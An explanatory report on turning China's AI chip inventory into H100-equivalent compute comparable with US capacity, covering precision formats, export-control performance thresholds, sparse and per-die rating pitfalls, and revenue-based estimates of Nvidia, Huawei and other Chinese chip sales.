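# Converting Chinese AI chip counts into compute comparable with United States capacity

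## What a chip count leaves out

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are the processors on which companies train and run AI models. Comparisons of Chinese and American computing capacity ("compute") usually start from the number of these chips in each country, but that number alone can be very misleading. Nvidia, the American market leader, designed its H20 chip to stay within US limits on exports to China. Its B300 was the flagship of 2025. Each counts as one chip, but the B300 can perform more than ten times as many arithmetic operations per second. The B300's lead in memory speed is much smaller, so the size of the gap depends on the work the chips are doing.

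Chip counts distort worldwide figures too. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 but over 66% of the computing capacity. The problem is worse for China because its chips include old Nvidia flagships, cut-down export models, smuggled new Nvidia chips, and chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

### What an AI chip does

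A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists largely of stored numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. To produce an output, a computer multiplies the parameters by the numbers that represent the input and adds up the results, layer after layer. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so an accelerator chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work on them at the same time. Makers rate the chip in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), counting each addition or multiplication as one operation. The rated figure is a peak that assumes every unit is constantly busy.

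A chip has several peak speeds because its speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Lower precision usually means more rounding error. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) explains that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H20, goes down to 8 bits and the newer Blackwell generation to 4. A comparison therefore has to fix a precision first. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 950PR outperforms the H20 by a factor of 2.8, but adds that nobody can verify it because Hopper chips have no native 4-bit arithmetic to compare with Huawei's.

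A chip's arithmetic units need data, which is held in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Memory capacity limits how large a model one chip can hold, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read what it holds. Models too large for one chip have to be spread over several, which exchange intermediate results through the interconnect, the links between chips. These links differ widely in speed. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put Nvidia's NVLink at up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip, compared with 64 for the common PCIe 4.0 standard.

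A chip falls short of its peak whenever its arithmetic units have to wait for data. Utilization is the share of the peak that a job achieves. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Blablová and Rahman cite, H100s reached about 70–75% of their 16-bit peak on dense matrix multiplication, the operation that suits them best. A whole training run achieves lower utilization because it also has to move data between chips and recover from faults. Training utilization is usually measured as model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak arithmetic that a run spends on the model's necessary computation. MFU excludes operations that chips repeat to save memory.

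Which shortage limits performance depends on the job. Training adjusts a model's parameters by passing huge amounts of data through it, typically on thousands of chips working in step, and relies heavily on arithmetic and on the links between chips. Inference, which means using a finished model, has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt, and because the whole prompt is available at once, it can apply each parameter it fetches to many words together. In decode, the chip produces the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can't start a token until it has finished the one before.

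When a chip decodes for one user, its speed depends far more on memory bandwidth than on FLOP/s. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, on a single H100. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for every new token, which takes about 21 milliseconds at its memory bandwidth of 3,300 gigabytes per second. The calculation, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Doubling the FLOP/s would barely shorten the wait, while doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly halve it. Operators reduce the problem, but don't eliminate it, by serving many users at once so that they share each read of the parameters. This is why an H20 can be good for inference despite being poor for training.

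### The chips

Nvidia's recent generations are Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell. Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend.

| Chip | Maker and generation | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A100 / A800 | Nvidia, Ampere | The flagship of 2020, and its version for China with slower links |
| H100 / H800 | Nvidia, Hopper | The flagship of 2022, now the common unit of measurement, and its version for China with slower links |
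| H20 | Nvidia, Hopper | A later version for China, with little arithmetic and fast memory |
| H200 | Nvidia, Hopper | The H100's processor with more and faster memory |
| B200 / B300 | Nvidia, Blackwell | The flagships of 2024 and 2025, with 4-bit arithmetic |
| Ascend 910B / 910C | Huawei | The mainstay of China's domestic supply; the 910C has twice the rated arithmetic of the 910B |
| Ascend 950PR / 950DT | Huawei | The next generation: Huawei aims the PR at prefill and recommendation systems, the DT at decode and training |

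Several smaller Chinese designers, among them Cambricon and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu, add to the domestic supply.

### Why China holds this mix

Chinese firms could buy the A100 freely until 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, restricted chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic performance but had slower links.

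BIS itself acknowledged that its first rule still let China buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. On 17 October 2023, BIS replaced the rule's test of link speed with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length, and performance density is TPP divided by the processor's area. Under the new limits, the A800 and H800 needed export licences. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance, but it has ample memory bandwidth, which the new limits did not cover.

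In April 2025 the US government closed that gap too. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that on 9 April the government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS approved sales again that August, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports by the end of the year.

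Each of these rules restricted a different property, and Nvidia's redesigns sacrificed only that property. China's Nvidia chips therefore have different weaknesses, and no single discount applies to all of them. In 2020, BIS separately extended its controls to any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei. This cut off Huawei's legal access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. Huawei has since had to build up another manufacturing chain in China.

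On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It also capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to US customers.

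Few of the chips have arrived. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler spoke of a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but each company had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. She gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that Beijing was restricting imports.

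About 600,000 more chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales, which would buy only about 70,000 chips at close to the H100's launch price of $34,000. If the two people are right, most of the chips must have been sold in other quarters or still be unsold.

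### From a count to a capacity

To get from such an inventory to one figure for a country, an analyst has to multiply four things for each type of chip and add up the results:

national effective compute = sum over chip types of (number × conversion weight × achieved fraction × share available for use)

Estimates of the number of chips sold openly come from sources such as company reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compiles them by designer, model and period. Estimates for smuggled chips are closer to guesses.

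The conversion weight expresses one chip in a common unit, most commonly the H100-equivalent (H100e). ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, calculates the weight by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same processor as the H100, and its better memory isn't included in the calculation.

The achieved fraction is the part of the rated peak that the chip delivers in practice. It differs between training and inference, so a country needs a separate compute total for each. Analysts can also count it twice. If a test finds that a Huawei chip does 60% of an H100's work on the same task, that result already reflects both the chip's lower peak and the share of that peak it achieved. Anyone who uses the 60% as a weight and then applies a further discount for Huawei's troublesome software is probably counting the software problem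 twice.

The share available for use accounts for chips that their supposed owners can't use, such as those that have burned out or are waiting for a data center with enough electricity. Counted as fully available, the H200s in Hong Kong would come to 600,000 H100e, more than a fifth of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China's compute. But their share available on the mainland is zero until Beijing lets them in. Chinese firms can also use chips they don't own. ChinaTalk's total includes about a million H100e outside China that they can rent through the cloud, though a US rule of November 2026 has begun to restrict this access.

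The American count needs adjusting for the same factors as the Chinese one, because American chips also run below their peak, and some also wait for power or serve foreign customers. Discounting only one side can produce almost any ratio. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1 at rated performance. If, for illustration, Chinese chips achieved 30% of their peak and American chips 40%, the ratio would rise to a little under 10 to 1. Applying the 30% to China while leaving American chips at their rated peak would raise it to 24 to 1.

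Even when an analyst gets all four factors right, the formula assumes that capacity can be pooled, but a training run needs its chips in one place or in a few well-connected places. Blablová and Rahman point out that China's domestic chips are scattered among dozens of developers. The national total can therefore be large while no single company has enough chips for a leading model.

### Two meanings of "effective compute"

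In the formula, "effective compute" means hardware capacity adjusted for usable performance. Researchers who study how AI models improve with scale often use the term more broadly, multiplying the operations in a training run by the gains from better algorithms. If this year's methods need a third of the operations that last year's needed for the same result, a run of the same size counts as three times as much effective compute.

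Some software improvements count as compute in the hardware sense, and others only in the wider sense. Code that keeps the same chips busier counts in the hardware sense because it raises the achieved fraction, while a new model design that needs fewer operations counts only in the wider sense. Gains from design are harder to assign to a country than chips are. A Chinese lab with a better design could match an American rival in the wider sense without acquiring more chips, but the rival might be using the same design a few months later.

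### Stock and flow

A total also needs a date if it measures stock, the capacity a country has accumulated, or a period if it measures flow, the capacity it adds in a given quarter or year. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, against about 20 million worldwide, is a stock, and so is Epoch AI's split of 72% to 10%. The Institute for Progress estimated a flow when it gave the United States a 21- to 49-fold advantage in compute produced in 2026, assuming China received no American chips, legal or smuggled. A sevenfold lead in stock and a lead of twenty-fold or more in flow can both be true because China bought much of its hardware while export rules were looser, and those chips are still running.

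The difference between stock and flow matters more because the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds steady and no chips fail or are retired, the most recent twelve months account for about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. A stock estimate that is a year old therefore misses more than half of the present total. A country that stops getting new chips keeps the ones it has, but loses most of its share of the world's capacity within a couple of years.

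## Converting chips by peak arithmetic

Most published comparisons take the conversion weight from the maker's data sheet, largely because anyone can check it. But a data sheet lists several speeds for the same chip. Nvidia's B300 is worth about three of Huawei's 910Cs or more than eight, depending on which speed an analyst picks.

### The H100-equivalent

Written out, the weight that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk use is:

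weight in H100e = the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

The 1,979 trillion is the H100's peak. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication and doesn't save time by skipping zeros. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 trillion for the H20. Dividing 296 by 1,979 gives 0.15, so a million H20s count as 150,000 H100e.

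Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It picked 8-bit precision because it understands that the major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely for training as well as inference. It says the choice of precision rarely matters, since most chips double their speed when the number of bits is halved. That assumption was safe for the chips of 2022 but is much less safe for the newest ones.

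Chips can store 8-bit numbers as integers (INT8) or in floating point (FP8). INT8's 256 possible values are evenly spaced. FP8 uses some of its bits as an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and farther apart elsewhere, and they cover a much wider range. This suits training, where the numbers vary widely in size. INT8 works for running many finished models, but developers have to rescale the numbers carefully to fit. Epoch AI accepts either format, which raises China's total because the A100, the 910B and the 910C support INT8 but not FP8.

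Some older chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses the highest rating a chip has at 8 bits or more. For AMD's MI250X, that is about 383 trillion operations per second, or 0.19 H100e. Its weight would be twice as high if chips were compared at 16 bits.

### Weights for the main chips

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Weight (H100e) |
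|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| A100, A800 | 624 (INT8 only) | 0.32 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| AMD MI308X | about 1,310 | 0.66 |
| B200, B300 in 8-chip servers | 4,500 | 2.27 |
| B200, B300 in 72-chip racks | 5,000 | 2.53 |
| Ascend 910B | 560–800 (INT8 only) | 0.34 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500–1,600 (INT8 only, assumed) | 0.77 |
| Ascend 950PR, 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| Cambricon | about 510 (implied) | 0.26 |
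| Hygon | about 330 (implied) | 0.17 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 300 (implied) | 0.15 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 255 (implied) | 0.13 |

ChinaTalk publishes a chip count and an H100e total for each chip type, so dividing the total by the count gives the weight it used. The MI308X's weight is 0.66, half the 1.32 that Epoch AI's sales data imply for the MI300X, the chip AMD cut down to make the MI308X. ChinaTalk gives no ratings for the last four rows, so the speeds shown there are its weights multiplied by 1,979, and each is an average over the models the company has sold. The weights for smaller Chinese designers fall in the same range, from 0.15 for Moore Threads to 0.24 for MetaX.

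Huawei's figures are less certain than Nvidia's. The 910B's usual 16-bit rating is 320 trillion operations per second, and Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists 640 trillion for INT8, which would make the weight 0.32. But You and colleagues found variants of the 910B with 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion. They double those figures for INT8 and sample from the whole range, which puts the weight between 0.28 and 0.40. ChinaTalk's 0.34 and the 0.35 in Epoch AI's sales data are both reasonable midpoints.

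They found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so they assumed it was also double the 16-bit rating, which sources put at 780 to 800 trillion. Their data imply a weight of 0.77. Epoch AI's September 2026 report on Huawei avoids this assumption by dividing the 910C's 16-bit rating by the H100's 989 trillion, which gives 0.79 to 0.81. The difference of a few hundredths matters little compared with the uncertainty about how many 910Cs exist.

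A single Nvidia chip name can also cover versions with different speeds. Blackwell chips in the GB200 and GB300 systems, most of which are racks of 72, have ratings 10% higher than standalone ones, according to You et al. ChinaTalk uses the rack figure for the B200, "about 2.5". The H100 also comes as a plug-in card, the H100 PCIe, which Nvidia rates in its data sheet at about three-quarters of the standard version. Counting each of those cards as 1.0 would overstate a shipment's compute by almost a third.

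### Total processing performance

US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's dense speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If a chip works at several precisions, regulators use the highest product. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its 16-bit product, 989 × 16 = 15,824, differs only because of rounding. The H20's TPP is 2,368 at either precision (296 × 8 or 148 × 16).

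Regulators have long adjusted operation counts. *Back to Bits* (2025), a paper on measuring computer performance, traces the practice from a 1991 metric that scaled speeds by bit width, through a 2006 metric that emphasized 64-bit arithmetic, to TPP. It cites the changing correction factors as evidence that operations are no longer a fair unit of comparison, because new number formats keep changing what one operation is worth.

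*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, October 2023) set the current thresholds in two simplified control paragraphs, a and b. A data-center chip is controlled if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density (TPP per square millimeter) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
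| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, is just over the first threshold. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1% below the 2,400 limit. Its processor measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, a little below the 3.2 limit. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described the design as "perfectly straddling the line" on both counts. The limit of 21,000 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule is also just above an existing product, AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900. The H200, at 15,832, is well below it.

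TPP and H100e give the same ratio between two chips when both chips' TPP comes from 8-bit arithmetic, because the factor of 8 cancels. The H20, for example, has 15% of the H100's TPP and an H100e weight of 0.15. Adding 4-bit arithmetic doesn't by itself change this agreement. The B200 performs 9,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, exactly twice its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is 36,000 at either precision and its ratio to the H100 stays at 2.27.

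TPP and H100e diverge when a chip's 4-bit speed is more than double its 8-bit speed, as it is on the B300. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the chip at 13,500 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, 50% more than the B200, with no gain at 8 or 16 bits. The B300's TPP is therefore 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's, but it still counts as 2.27 H100e.

The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Epoch AI used TPP to compare performance per dollar and found that the newer GB300 delivered 2.33 times as much as an H100, against 1.76 for the GB200. The GB300's advantage over the GB200 comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits its figure would be about 1.55, making it a worse buy than the GB200.

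Labels don't always show which measure an analyst used. The main text of Epoch AI's report on Huawei describes its unit as total processing power relative to an H100, but according to a footnote, the calculation divides 8-bit speeds. The two measures give the same results for Huawei's chips but differ by half for the B300, so anyone reusing the comparison's American figures should follow the footnote.

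### How precision changes the ratio

Comparing the 910C with the B300 shows how much the choice of precision can change the result. The table uses 800 trillion operations per second for the 910C at 16 bits and twice that for INT8. If a chip doesn't support a format, the table uses its figure for a higher precision that it does support.

| Arithmetic the job uses | 910C (trillion/s) | B300 (trillion/s) | 910Cs per B300 |
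|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 800 | 2,250 | 2.8 |
| 8-bit, each chip's faster format | 1,600 (INT8) | 4,500 (FP8) | 2.8 |
| 8-bit floating point only | 800 (at 16 bits) | 4,500 | 5.6 |
| 4-bit, where INT8 will do instead | 1,600 (INT8) | 13,500 | 8.4 |
| 4-bit, where only floating point will do | 800 (at 16 bits) | 13,500 | 16.9 |

The first two rows agree because both chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. This is why Epoch AI says precision rarely matters. The third row applies to a job that needs FP8, such as a training run designed around it. A 910C would have to do that work at 16 bits, and its INT8 rating, which gives it most of its weight, would not help.

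Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the 950PR is the only Chinese-made AI processor with FP8. If so, chips without FP8 make up about 1.0 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, which predates volume sales of the 950PR. For a job that needed FP8, those chips would run at roughly half their rated 8-bit speed, and China's total would fall by about 18%. The American total would also fall because it includes A100s, so the ratio would change by less than 18%.

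Comparing chips only by INT8 would be just as misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* explains that Nvidia made room for the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic partly by cutting its integer arithmetic. Lockwood's specification tables give the B300 only 154 trillion INT8 operations per second, a thirtieth of its FP8 speed. By that measure, the flagship B300 would count as about half an H20. Labs that own B300s use FP8 instead, so it is more sensible to rate each chip by its faster 8-bit format.

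The 4-bit rows have the largest ratios and need the most care. They apply to work that developers can do at 4 bits without losing too much quality, which is more common in inference than in training. A 910C can also store a model's parameters at 4 bits and expand them before calculating, which saves memory and the time spent reading it but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

Even when both chips support 4-bit arithmetic, the gap between them depends on the precision used for the comparison. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950 at 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 1,000 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits but 4.5 times as fast at 8 bits, because moving from 8 bits to 4 triples the B300's speed and only doubles the Ascend's.

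Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, breaks the pattern of throughput doubling from 16 bits to 8. Nvidia's preliminary specifications list 4,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8, more than four times as many. A Rubin chip therefore equals about four H100s or five 910Cs at 16 bits, and almost nine H100s or eleven 910Cs at 8 bits. As American companies install Rubin, the standard 8-bit comparison will show a wider lead over China than a 16-bit one, even if nothing changes on the Chinese side. Whether the extra lead is a real advantage depends on how much of their work the labs can move to 8 bits.

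### Huawei's 950PR and the H20

Huawei's best-known performance claim has the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, the company launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card built around the 950PR, claiming nearly three times the H20's performance. The more precise figure is 2.8 times, which nobody can verify because the H20 lacks 4-bit arithmetic.

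Epoch AI's figures for the 950PR allow a partial check of the 2.8 claim. The chip is rated at 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, which is 6.8 times the H20's highest rating of 296 trillion at 8 bits. With both chips at 8 bits, the ratio is 3.4. Neither ratio matches 2.8, so Huawei probably didn't get its figure by simply dividing these ratings. It may have timed a particular task, or the card may run below the chip's full speed. Nobody outside the company can determine the reason without the test conditions.

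Comparing one chip's 4-bit speed with another's 8-bit speed can be fair when a model gives equally good answers at 4 bits, because the 950PR's faster mode is then a real advantage over a chip that lacks it. But the same comparison has to apply to American chips, and on that basis a B300 is equivalent to 46 H20s.

Mixing the two conventions in one inventory is a tempting error. Dividing the 950PR's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed gives a weight of 1.01, twice the correct 0.51. This kind of error may explain Tom's Hardware's statement that the 950PR performs between the H100 and the H200. Those two chips have identical peak arithmetic, so no chip can fall between them on that measure. For work that depends on memory bandwidth, the 950PR is well behind even the H20, with 1.6 terabytes per second against 4.0.

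### Sparse ratings and double dies

Developers can prune a neural network so that two of every four neighboring parameters are zero. Nvidia's recent chips can skip those zeros, and the company often advertises this "sparse" speed, which is usually double the dense speed. Its H100 data sheet lists a sparse speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the formula uses the dense speed, which is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Most networks don't have this pattern of zeros. Qualcomm (2025), which also makes AI processors, calls the dense figure the practical and realistic one.

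An analyst who takes the 3,958 at face value and enters the 910C at its dense 1,600 will give the Huawei chip a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.81. Repeating this error across a whole inventory would double the apparent American lead. *Back to Bits* argues that labeling operations by type and sparsity is cumbersome at best and can make comparisons worse.

Halving the sparse figure usually corrects the error, but not for the newest chips. Nvidia lists eight B300s at 144 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second sparse and 108 quadrillion dense, so halving would understate their speed by a third. Rubin's headline 4-bit figure of 50 quadrillion is sparse, and its dense figure, which Nvidia lists under training, is 35 quadrillion. The specialist site Tom's Hardware appears to have put a dense figure beside a sparse one in a comparison of Blackwell chips. It lists 8-bit speeds of 4.5 quadrillion for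 the B200 and 10 quadrillion for the B300, although Nvidia rates the two equally at 8 bits.

Another factor of two comes from the word "chip", which can mean a single piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package with its memory. A Blackwell or 910C package contains two processor dies. The weights in this section are per package, so a count of dies needs half the weight. You et al. found that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies, and the number of packages was three million. Multiplying six million by the per-package weight of 2.5 would have overstated the computing power by 7.5 million H100e.

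Nvidia has also changed its own counting convention. It announced its Rubin rack as the NVL144, after the number of dies, and later renamed the same hardware the NVL72, after the number of packages.

### Changing the reference chip

As the H100 ages, some analysts have begun to quote totals in B300-equivalents. Changing the unit doesn't change the ratio between two countries' totals, provided that everything else stays fixed. Suppose one country has 100,000 910Cs and 100,000 H20s, and another has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 B300s. With the weights above, the first has 92,000 H100e and the second 327,000, a ratio of 3.6. Dividing both totals by 2.27 converts them to about 40,500 and 144,000 B300-equivalents, and the ratio is still 3.6.

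Changing the precision affects the two sides differently. Suppose the same chips run a model at 4 bits where they can and at 8 bits otherwise. The first country gains nothing, because none of its chips has a faster 4-bit mode. In the second, the B300s' output triples and the H100s' stays the same, so the ratio rises to 8.5. Applying a single conversion factor to both totals would miss this change, because it would leave the ratio the same.

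In practice the two changes tend to occur together, because an analyst who adopts the B300 as the unit may also adopt its headline 4-bit rating. "100,000 B300-equivalents" could then mean 227,000 H100e at 8 bits, 341,000 by TPP, or 682,000 if the analyst compared the B300's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed. The B300 is a poor unit unless its user states the precision. The H100 is a little safer because it has no native 4-bit mode, so analysts can't rate it below 8 bits.

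### Strengths and omissions

Peak arithmetic has advantages as a basis for comparison. The data are public, and Epoch AI's hardware database, which draws mainly on makers' data sheets, covers more than 180 accelerators. The total is a weighted sum, so anyone who disagrees with one chip's weight can replace it without changing the others and see how much it matters. Raising the 910C's weight from 0.77 to 0.81, for example, adds about 26,000 H100e to ChinaTalk's total, or less than 1%. Few other performance measures exist for such a wide range of chips, especially the smaller Chinese ones, so an analyst who wants to include every chip may have no alternative.

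However, the weight reflects only peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, interconnect and software. T-Head's chips and the H20 both have a weight of 0.15, yet the H20 has some of the fastest memory of any chip in China's inventory. SemiAnalysis found the H20 over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, so a weight of 0.15 is far too low for that job.

The error for Huawei's chips is probably in the opposite direction. Epoch AI expects them to deliver less in practice than their H100e weights suggest, because Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. A single correction to China's total can't fix both errors, because Huawei's chips need a lower weight and the other chip needs a higher one.

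## Counting legally imported and domestic chips

An analyst has to multiply a conversion weight by a chip count, but neither Nvidia nor Huawei publishes how many chips it has sold in China. For Nvidia, analysts divide its reported revenue by the price of a chip. Huawei discloses much less, so they estimate its count by tracking the parts that go into its chips. Both methods depend on a few inputs that outsiders can only estimate.

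### Nvidia's sales in China

Epoch AI starts with the part of Nvidia's data-center revenue that Nvidia reports as compute, which excludes networking equipment. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia has told investors.

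This step is easier for China than for most markets because Nvidia designed separate chips for Chinese customers. While the H20 was Nvidia's main product for Chinese data centers, China and the H20 accounted for nearly the same share of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI estimates the H20's share at about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence to export it.

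The last step is to divide sales by the price per chip. Epoch AI uses a price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per H20 in 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025. Thirteen percent of $102.3 billion is $13.3 billion, and Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. The table shows both amounts divided by the highest, middle and lowest prices.

| Period and H20 revenue | Highest price | Middle price | Lowest price |
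|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024–Jan 2025, $13.3 billion | 887,000 (at $15,000) | 1,090,000 (at $12,200) | 1,330,000 (at $10,000) |
| Feb–Apr 2025, $4.6 billion | 354,000 (at $13,000) | 404,000 (at $11,400) | 460,000 (at $10,000) |
| Total | 1.24 million | 1.49 million | 1.79 million |

The middle column comes within 2,000 of the 1,495,352 H20s that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI's data. The match is partly luck, since this version skips the deduction for software and nobody knows the true count that precisely. Lowering the 2024 price from $15,000 to $10,000 raises that year's count by half. Each percentage point of revenue share in the 2024 fiscal period changes the count by about 84,000 H20s. Because an H20 has a weight of 0.15, the range from 1.24 to 1.79 million chips spans only 82,000 H100e.

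Nvidia sold both the A800 and the H800 to China between late 2022 and October 2023, so analysts also have to estimate how much was spent on each. At Epoch AI's middle prices, a billion dollars buys about 82,000 A800s, equivalent to 26,000 H100e, or 34,000 H800s, equivalent to 34,000 H100e. An error in the split therefore distorts the chip count much more than the compute estimate.

Epoch AI's revenue model can be checked against figures Jensen Huang announced in late 2025. He said Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, along with what amounts to 3 million Blackwell packages. The model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, about 15% too low. Huang's figures exclude China, so they don't directly test the model's China counts, which could easily be off by as much.

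### What China bought legally

| Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | about 460,000 |

H20s make up three-quarters of these chips but less than half of the compute, while H800s make up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the compute.

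ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide rather than a China-only version, so analysts have to estimate what fraction of global sales went to China.

Chips made for the Chinese market can also be sold elsewhere. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter after the April 2025 restriction, but it sold about $650 million of them to customers outside China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. At Epoch AI's middle price, that is about 57,000 chips that an analyst could wrongly count as China's.

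ChinaTalk's total leaves out Chinese orders for H200s, whose regulatory status was still unresolved. Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May 2026, according to the think tank Brookings. Nvidia's later licensed Hopper sales, worth $2.4 billion, would add 70,000 to 94,000 chips and raise the legal total to between 530,000 and 560,000 H100e. The higher chip count assumes a price of $25,600 each, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The new total is probably too high for mainland China, because ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their chip allowances abroad.

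### What Chinese companies have sold

ChinaTalk's domestic count comes to about 2.4 million chips and 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

| Designer and chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
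| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

Huawei accounts for about half of the chips and more than three-quarters of the compute. Its rows match Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025, so they leave out everything Huawei has made since. Some of the smaller companies' figures stop around June 2025, but doubling them would not change the total much because Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren together come to 37,000 H100e.

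Cambricon's chips are the easiest of any Chinese designer's to count because the company is publicly listed and publishes its accounts. Its 2025 annual report discloses sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds. To count only the Siyuan 590, the company's data-center chip, Epoch AI subtracts the small chips that Cambricon sells for use outside data centers. It estimates that these sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024. Dividing their 2025 revenue of 3.39 million yuan by that price gives 7,204 small chips, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s.

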